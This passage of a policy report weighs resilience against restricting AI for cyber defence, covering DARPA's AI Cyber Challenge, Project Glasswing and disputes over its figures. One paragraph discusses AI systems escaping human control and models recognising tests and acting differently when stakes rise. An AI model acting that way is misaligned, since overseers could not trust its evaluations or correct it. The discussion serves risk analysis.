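She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

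Toner would instead make the most of the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available. Suppose a frontier model becomes able to break into hospital software in January, and an open-weight model can do the same a year later. Hospitals and their suppliers would have 12 months to prepare. A clear warning from tests the previous July would give them 18 months. If developers also held back the open-weight model for six months, hospitals and suppliers would have 24 months.

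Toner supports both ways of gaining time. She would use that time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new AI abilities into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She presents these measures as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Many don't involve AI, so the plan is broader than using good AI to stop bad AI.

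The buffer may be too short for work on this scale. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She doubts that society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict.

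### The case for restricting models anyway

Toner's essay replies to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. As Toner summarises their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models against theft, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping attackers. Control would be this strict because a single attack could kill millions of people, and an approach that improves after each failure is poorly suited to that kind of attack. Toner accepts that danger, and that some people would attempt such attacks, but she doesn't think governments could keep the restrictions working for long.

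Restrictions are easier to defend as a way to gain time. When Toner questions supporters of nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can adapt. She favours such limited delays herself. Whether nonproliferation and resilience conflict therefore depends largely on how long the restrictions last and what people do in the meantime.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also become more open to short delays. In 2025, they wrote that nonproliferation measures, "with limited exceptions", make AI risks worse in the long run. In a 2026 essay, they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger, and that the transition won't be smooth by default. But they argue that if restrictions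 gain only a few months, the urgent task is to invest in resilience.

Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 reply, bases his case for restrictions on threats that nobody has foreseen. He argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies because its abilities can surprise even its developers. He thinks governments are therefore justified in stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such rules restrict companies that have harmed nobody, to prevent harms that may never occur. They also doubt that governments would stop at these rules, because each new technology with dangerous uses would be a reason to extend them.

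Some forms of resilience don't require identifying specific threats in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger free press, more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which could help in many kinds of crisis. This approach is reasonable for shocks that a society can survive and learn from, but less convincing for a new kind of attack that kills many people before anyone recognises it.

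There is more disagreement about AI systems that escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero. They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail these early trials, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

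This works only if the system behaves the same way when the stakes rise, which is less certain as models increasingly recognise tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument. She is much less confident that people could adapt to it, because they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

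Some measures that build resilience could make this danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open-weight releases and more competition would spread defensive tools but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. However, a government that changed course could stop only future releases.

Resilience also moves much of the cost from AI developers to everyone else. For example, a hospital that needs better email filters because criminals have better models has to pay for them itself. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from beneficial ones, but that no legal tool exists to make them do so.

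### Safeguards tied to named threats

AI developers' safety frameworks combine the two approaches. A company names a threat, decides what level of ability would make a model dangerous, and promises to add safeguards when a model reaches that level. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

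OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff report on the model's abilities and on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders. The company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them.

OpenAI sometimes takes precautions before tests prove that a model is dangerous. In December 2025, it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg. It was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and making them better at defensive security work, and it planned an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders.

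In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the earlier framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers models OpenAI has released and some that it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that rules focused on release miss internal models, though these may pose some of the most serious future risks.

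Thresholds for named threats can miss other dangers, and one company's safeguards don't bind its competitors. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This has some logic, because one company's refusal to help attackers achieves less when they can use another model. But OpenAI could then relax its safeguards just as hospitals and other targets faced greater threats.

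### Evidence and money for resilience

Bengio and colleagues conclude that resilience is a useful extra layer of protection, but that most resilience measures are untested against AI-related harm. They group these measures by whether they help society resist a shock, keep working during it, recover afterwards or become less vulnerable to the next one. A hospital could require a second proof of identity at login, isolate infected systems, restore its records from backups and report the attack so that others can learn from it.

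Security teams have plenty of experience with attacks like this, so their response plans are relatively mature. Tools for detecting AI-generated content are much less developed. Most of Bengio and colleagues' examples come from threats that didn't involve AI, and they found little concrete evidence of how well the measures would work against threats that do. They also warn that weakness in one place can undo preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

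Funding for resilience is also small compared with investment in AI. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for societal resilience, and the UK AI Security Institute offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but only part of it will go to resilience.

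Kapoor and Narayanan blame the shortfall partly on how governments work. To build resilience, legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and many schools, hospitals and utilities have to improve their defences, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. They admit that the US government is bad at the slower kind of policymaking, which makes restrictions tempting. They still want the government to improve, because one breakthrough that lowered the cost of training could make restrictions ineffective and leave the country exposed.

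## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: machines that find and fix flaws

From 2023 to 2025, the US military research agency DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a large government-funded test of a threat-specific defence. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. The threat was attackers exploiting flaws in open-source code, the freely available software that hospitals, banks and utilities build into their own systems. The organisers planted most of the flaws so they could count how many each system found and fixed.

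### The rules of the final

Forty-two teams entered. Seven won $2 million each at a semifinal in August 2024, according to DARPA (2024), and went on to the final in 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the seven systems' code and results, gives the fullest account of that final. Many of its authors belong to the winning team, though organisers and members of two rival teams also contributed.

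The systems ran for about 143 hours on their own. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored tasks used 24 real projects, from the data-transfer tool curl to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code. In 32 of the tasks, the system looked for flaws that a proposed code change would introduce. In the other 16, it searched the whole program.

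The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand, so that a language model couldn't simply recall a published repair. This was a sensible precaution, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) later found in *PatchBench* that about a quarter of AI agents' patches for a public set of older flaws closely resembled the developers' original ones.

To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave. A proof earned 1 to 2 points and a working patch 3 to 6. The organisers set these values by estimating how much developer time each submission would save. A good patch saves more because a developer who receives only a proof still has to fix the flaw. A system could gain up to 7 more points for correctly linking a flaw to its patch, and could lose as many for a wrong link.

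Speed and accuracy also affected the score. A submission made at the last minute earned half as much as an immediate one. A system lost about 6% of its points on a task if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong.

### Combining language models with older tools

All seven finalists relied partly on fuzzing, a decades-old technique in which a tool runs a program repeatedly with altered inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzers are fast, but random changes rarely produce a valid PDF or get past a check for a particular pattern. A language model can read the code, work out what kind of input the program requires and write a short script to generate inputs for the fuzzer to vary. In five of the systems, a model also tried to write the crashing input itself.

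Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing alone to see how much the language models had added. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs tend to have stricter formats. Six of the finalists each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Most of these were in tasks that gave the system a code change to examine, which suggests that the models were especially good at judging whether an edit was dangerous.

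Once a system had found an input that crashed the program, a model looked for the cause and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program, tried the crashing input again and, in six of the seven designs, ran the project's own tests. If the patch failed, the model used the error messages to try again. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, had eight different patching agents and stopped when one produced a patch that passed. Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, divided the work into small steps that mid-priced models could handle.

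### What the systems found and fixed

Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Early news reports gave lower percentages because the organisers had first counted 70 planted flaws. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

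No single system did as well as all seven combined. Atlantis found 43 flaws, according to the winning team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

| Place | Team | Score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta (Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities) | 393 | $4 million |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | 219 | $3 million |
| 3 | Theori | 211 | $1.5 million |

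Most of the gap between first and second place came from differences in reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, then almost stopped scoring, probably because one Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found nearly as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using fairly ordinary techniques could have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

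DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the average for any successful submission, including a simple judgement on whether another tool's warning was right, so it is not the average cost of a repair. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure is too high for a single system, because the teams duplicated one another's work, but it excludes two years of salaries.

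The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported 18 of these and 11 patches, all for Java programs, according to CyberScoop. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste, who works at OSTIF, a group that helped report the flaws to the projects, gives a total of 27 and says engineers reproduced them all.

But not all of them were security problems. Developers had already fixed some, and others fell outside a project's own threat model. For example, the developers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, warn users to expect any type of error when it processes a file, so they don't treat these errors as vulnerabilities.

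### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

The final showed that AI systems can repair flaws in real code without human help, at least when the project already has testing tools and the flaw produces a visible failure. Human experts still had to check the patches afterwards, because a patch can stop the crash and pass every automatic test but still be wrong.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026) give an example from the programming language PHP in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. A PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints crashed when the endpoints had certain combinations of types. An obvious patch is to reject such combinations with an error. This stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but the function is supposed to accept some combinations, such as a number and a numeral stored as text. The patch would break any program that relied on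 this. The developers' repair kept the feature, and they added a test that the obvious patch fails.

Such mistakes are common. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running a model from early 2025. It produced 53 patches that passed the automatic checks, but reviewers judged 20 of them wrong. Even the more accurate finalists got roughly a fifth of their patches wrong.

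Newer models have reduced the problem. For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers tried ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 flaws and reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code the year before, but about a fifth of their passing patches were still wrong. The most common error was changing something the program was supposed to do. Other wrong patches hid the crash without fixing its cause.

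Shen and colleagues set a harder test in September 2026. They chose 213 flaws whose cause lay some distance from the crash and moved them into newer versions of the code, so that agents couldn't copy an old repair. They then tested each patch on related crashing inputs and on harmless ones. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97% of cases but properly fixed only 59% of the flaws. Atlantis fixed 48%, even with newer models and four times the budget. In about a year, general-purpose agents had overtaken a system that experts had built for the job. Its designers had included fixed procedures to guide weaker models, and these now seem to hinder newer ones.

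The lowest success rate comes from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The company, which makes a password manager, asked two models to repair six recent flaws that needed changes in several places. Of 6,080 patches, 26% removed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered, while 54% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Correct guidance raised the success rate to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. The company later acknowledged that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the agents' performance. The flaws were also unusually complicated, so 26% is a poor guide to routine repairs.

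A wrong patch can be worse for a hospital than a late one. Staff may think they have closed a hole that is still open, or the update may break the records software. One partial remedy is to have several agents write patches and another choose among them. In Team Atlanta's tests, this did at least as well as the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. Google's Chrome team uses a similar arrangement, in which a developer reviews the final patch. However, AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, points out that Google hasn't published how often the repairs fail.

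### After the competition

Four teams released their systems as open source on the day of the results, and the other three followed. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that brought the technology into real critical software. But *OSS-CRS*, by Chin, Kim and colleagues, reports that more than half a year later the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them. Each depended on a cloud setup that the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines.

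Chin and colleagues, who include several members of Team Atlanta, built a framework called OSS-CRS that can run these systems on an ordinary computer and combine them. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the framework became a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, in April 2026. Woeste lists what three of the teams have found since the final.

| Team | Flaws found since the final | Repairs reported |
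|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 9, with 8 more in progress |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other programs | Not given |

The last column depends on open-source maintainers, whom the competition left out. The organisers judged every patch in the final, but in ordinary projects maintainers decide whether to accept one, and many already have more reports than they can read. Chin and colleagues note that curl stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The developers of FFmpeg, a video tool, complained that Google was sending them valid bugs without repairs. A system that also supplies a patch addresses that complaint, but somebody still has to check the patch, and human review was also the bottleneck in Project Glasswing.

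Woeste describes how AI agents could reduce this work by comparing each finding with a project's threat model before anyone reports it. Such an agent could have discarded the Apache POI errors.

The competition also had no live attackers trying to exploit the planted flaws before the systems repaired them, or changing tactics when a repair succeeded. No hospital had to install the patches either. The results are therefore good evidence of how fast AI can write a repair, but very little evidence of how many break-ins it would prevent.

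### Whether defenders should train AI to attack

The input that proves a flaw is real can also be the first step in exploiting it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt the finalists' systems, which anyone can download. They think publishing the systems still helps defenders more than attackers, because the systems repair flaws as well as find them.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) go much further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, concluding that defenders need AI agents skilled in attack. They reason that safeguards on models don't bind criminals who run open-weight models or train their own. Agents that can attack would help defenders predict which flaws criminals will use, so a company that makes hospital software could repair those first. Like Murphy and Stone, Zhuo and colleagues expect cheap AI attacks to reach small organisations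 that criminals used to ignore, and they add that such attacks could be profitable even if most failed.

They would confine these agents to closed, audited practice networks and use what the agents learned to train defence-only agents. This plan is open to their own criticism of access limits, which they say fail because models leak or other people copy them. An agent trained to attack could leak too. It may also be hard to pass on only the defensive skills, since a defender often has to trigger a flaw to prove that it exists.

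Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, agree that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but they have different priorities: defensive agents that work alongside conventional program analysis, software with provable protections, and early access to new models for defenders. Wenbo Guo, one of the lead authors, also co-wrote the later paper, so the two positions are not complete opposites.

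The AI Cyber Challenge supports a limited version of the claim that defenders need offensive skill. Most repairs started from a crash that the system had caused, and the finalists struggled when a failure left few clues about its origin. In one program, though, three of the finalists patched flaws they had never triggered, because they recognised the same mistake in several places. The finalists also didn't have to break into a computer or steal anything. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had machines attack one another's software, but the organisers dropped this from the AI Cyber Challenge.

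Skill in the later stages of an attack might still be useful for other kinds of defence. A hospital could use it to test whether its monitoring would detect an intruder already inside the network, but the competition had no task of that kind.

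## Project Glasswing: a restricted model for major software makers

In April 2026, eight months after the AI Cyber Challenge ended, the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing. The programme gave a group of large software makers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic thought too risky to release to everyone. The model was far better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. The AI Cyber Challenge had used planted flaws, but Glasswing's partners searched software that hospitals, banks and governments were already running.

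### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains why the company kept Mythos Preview from the public and let defenders use it first. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and worried that if one of them released its model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. It thought that no developer, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. The restricted release is an example of differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to a capable model than other users get. The plan depended on the adaptation buffer, since the partners had to fix the flaws in their software before attackers got a comparable model.

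Anthropic hadn't trained the model to hack. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, explains that the skill came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. A user gives the model a program and a short instruction. The model reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests those guesses and returns a report with a working exploit. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, from reconnaissance to full control. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Public models of the time did much worse.

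Twelve organisations received the model at launch, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. More than 40 others that Anthropic didn't name also got access. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The launch partners received the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source code. Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million of usage costs and to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic already barred them from all its models. Independent security researchers had no access either. SecurityWeek reports that since August, Anthropic's Claude Security service has let customers scan their code with a newer model, Mythos 5, without using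 the model directly.

None of the named partners is a hospital. A hospital would benefit indirectly, when Microsoft or Cisco repaired products that it already used.

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check most of these numbers, because software makers usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it.

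### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Anthropic itself also searched open-source software, and outsiders can follow this work more closely because Anthropic (2026) publishes the number of findings at each stage on a dashboard. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model reports, before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them. The maintainers decide whether to write a patch, and users decide when to install it. The table compares the latest counts with those that Anthropic (2026) gave when the dashboard opened.

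| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The May figures count only what Mythos Preview found, while the November figures also count what other Claude models found, so part of the growth comes from including more models.

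People can't review and report findings as fast as the models produce them. The outside firms more than tripled the number of candidates they had reviewed, but the number that nobody had reviewed or reported still grew from about 20,000 to about 28,000. By November, the firms had judged 6,009 findings real, but maintainers had received reports on fewer than a third of them. Some of the rest were already known, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

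Maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings reported to them, up from 6% in May. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure in May. Most reports were still inside the usual 90-day period for a repair, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the volunteers who look after much open-source software already had too much to do. The first reason has weakened, because every report from May had passed the 90-day mark by November and maintainers had still patched only 629 findings in total. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

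Companies repair their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could use. Anthropic says this was faster mainly because the companies were fixing software they controlled and didn't have to go through volunteers or a disclosure process. A better model would therefore do little for an open-source project that has no one with time to check its patches.

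The reviews also showed that the model often exaggerated how serious its findings were. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its candidates high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, but they agreed with the rating for only 1,094, about 62% of those checked.

The last stage is installing the patch, and nobody counts how often that happens. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but each device stays exposed until someone updates it. The same is true of a high-severity flaw that Anthropic's models found in DHIS2, a system many health ministries use to manage their data.

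### What changed at the companies with access

The dashboard omits what the partners found in their own products. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, measured that part of the programme from public records. Most disclosed flaws get an entry in the CVE list, a shared international register that gives the date, the product's maker and often who found the flaw. Mosk used all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 from a Chinese national database.

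The main comparison is between 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, which could not use any of Anthropic's models. It covers the six months before and after the launch and uses this equation:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. Access is 1 once a Glasswing firm has the model, and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more flaws than a small router maker. The month effect accounts for anything that changes every firm's disclosures at once. β measures how much faster disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms after these adjustments. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, and e raised to that power is about 2.2, so disclosures more than doubled. The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 a month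 each, so access added about 36.

This reading is correct only if disclosures at both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk tested this assumption by pretending the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. The groups also did not clearly diverge before March 2026, when the partners were already trying out the model. But the Chinese firms are a poor match in other ways. Most are tiny, averaging 0.6 disclosures a month, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what researchers can share abroad. The size of the effect varies with the comparison.

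| Comparison | Rise in disclosures at Glasswing firms |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | About 120% |
| The same firms, using counts instead of logarithms | About 210% |
| Only the 27 main Chinese technology firms | About 90% |
| 26 large firms outside China, until May 2026 | About 40% |

Large firms outside China are the most similar to the partners, but comparing the partners with them gives the smallest and least certain estimate. This is partly because Mosk had to end that comparison in May, since some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller at first, at about 27% and 68% in the first two months of access. The evidence strongly supports some increase in disclosures, but the claim that they more than doubled depends on the comparison with Chinese firms.

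The Chinese firms were also using AI. The best Chinese model scored 21.4 on a test of exploit writing, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview and about 40 for the strongest public American models. Mosk's estimate therefore measures the effect of having Mythos Preview when others have weaker models.

Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most, by a factor of 2.5. AI most easily finds flaws that a program can confirm automatically, such as those that cause a crash, but disclosures of flaws that require an understanding of what the software is supposed to do rose about as much. The firms also don't seem to have been clearing out old reports, since the typical wait between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

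Mosk's most direct evidence that the model helped comes from the firms' own security teams, whose published finds rose from about 4 a month at each firm to 32. But these finds account for only a third of the overall rise, or two fifths on a broader definition. Reports from outside each firm also tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of these people may have worked for another partner, but independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. Better public models, or the attention Glasswing attracted, could explain some of their reports.

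Mosk also looked for a repair bottleneck and didn't find one. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reports each flaw and when the fix appears. The Glasswing firms were no slower to fix these flaws than before, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Distributors of the Linux operating system still typically passed on fixes within a day.

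This seems to contradict Anthropic's dashboard, but Mosk could measure repair times only for flaws that somebody had fixed and disclosed. The extra disclosures come to about 470 a month across the 13 firms, while Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mosk acknowledges that the queue may consist of flaws that are still secret. The partners also have paid security teams, which most open-source projects lack.

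### Outside researchers and attackers

Large software makers have long paid independent researchers for each valid flaw they report. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers to see how their work changed when the companies began to find more flaws themselves. After Glasswing launched, a researcher who had previously searched only the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had never worked on that code, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Researchers were as likely to be active as before. Glasswing may therefore have helped companies outside the programme by leading skilled researchers to search their software.

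The change is smaller than the percentages make it seem, at about one fewer report every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had worked mostly on the Glasswing firms' code. Their reports may already have been falling relative to others', since Mosk's figures drift downwards during 2025. The study has no data on what the researchers earned.

Publishing more flaws could also have helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, mostly because of a fall in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers were already using before publication. Compared with Chinese firms, the fall is statistically significant over one month but not over three, and the reverse is true compared with the large firms outside China. Mosk calls the decline suggestive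 rather than established.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number of attacks doesn't. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed each month. Suppose the firms disclose 380 flaws in a month and attackers exploit 6.5 of them, or 1.7%. If the firms also find and disclose another 380 that no attacker knows about, the share halves but the number of attacks stays the same.

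Mosk found no evidence that attackers had used the additional flaws, which is reassuring because public exploit code had increased in line with disclosures. But there is also no evidence yet that Glasswing prevented attacks. Zero-days stayed at about four a month, and criminals had probably prepared most of those before April. Mosk could have detected a doubling of attacks with this data, but not a moderate rise or fall. The data also don't show when anyone installed a patch, so a hospital can't tell from this study whether it is safer.

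### The dispute over 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has been Glasswing's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity compares the 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". He adds that after early September, Anthropic recorded just 15 of those fixes but added almost 12,000 findings.

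KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, points out that Anthropic counted 629 patched findings on its dashboard but had marked only 217 of them as fixed in the ledger it publishes alongside the dashboard. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a finding. Anthropic reveals those details only when the disclosure period ends, and people can then use the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't altered them.

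The difference matters most for the trend. The dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity did his analysis in September, so by Anthropic's count maintainers had patched another 208 findings by November, rather than 15. Outsiders can trace the 217 more easily, but 629 is probably more accurate. VulnCheck's own records support this, because they contain 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, and software makers usually publish an entry together with a fix. Even 629 is small compared with 5,087 reports.

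VulnCheck also misread the duplicates. Anthropic had marked two ledger entries as duplicates in September and more than 1,650 by November. Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delayed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. The company found many of these among its reports in the autumn and stopped counting them, which is why the total reported to maintainers fell from October to November. The duplicates show that Anthropic sorted its findings poorly, which probably wasted some maintainers' time, but they aren't evidence that other people found the flaws first. The 18 findings that maintainers had patched by September, before Anthropic reported them, are better evidence of that.

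Garrity's complaint about severity is stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. This agrees with what Anthropic's own reviewers had found in May. Maintainers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first, so inflated ratings do harm when time is short.

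VulnCheck knows of attackers using only 2 of the 442 flaws and suggests that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them. Neither this figure nor Mosk's study, which relies partly on VulnCheck's records of attacks, can distinguish between these explanations.

The largest omission from VulnCheck's count is the flaws that partners find in their own products. Its 442 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, are those that credit Anthropic. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product with Mythos Preview, Anthropic doesn't enter it in the ledger. If Mosk's main estimate is right, the 13 firms disclosed more additional flaws in a typical month than VulnCheck credited to Anthropic in seven months. VulnCheck's criticism applies to the open-source part of Glasswing, while Mosk's good results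 apply mostly to the corporate part.

KIberblick also has an interest in the dispute, because it runs its own small AI search for flaws. Its staff check every finding before reporting it. They have reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that maintainers fix a larger share of flaws when they receive fewer, better-checked reports.

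### Reports without human review

Anthropic responded to the backlog by launching OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed findings directly to maintainers, on 8 October 2026. By then its models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and people had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join get regular free scans by the company's strongest models, but their maintainers must work out which findings are real. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a guide for applicants, recommends the service only to important projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

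The curl project, which Daniel Stenberg leads, joined at the end of October. On 5 November its maintainers received one email with 45 vulnerability reports and 23 ordinary bug reports. They assessed the 45 vulnerability reports within two weeks (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
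| Completely wrong | 1 |

The incorrect report recommended a change to safe code that would have introduced the flaw it described. VulnCheck had earlier reported that the curl project had judged 19 of 34 reports not to be vulnerabilities, but that count came from partway through the assessment.

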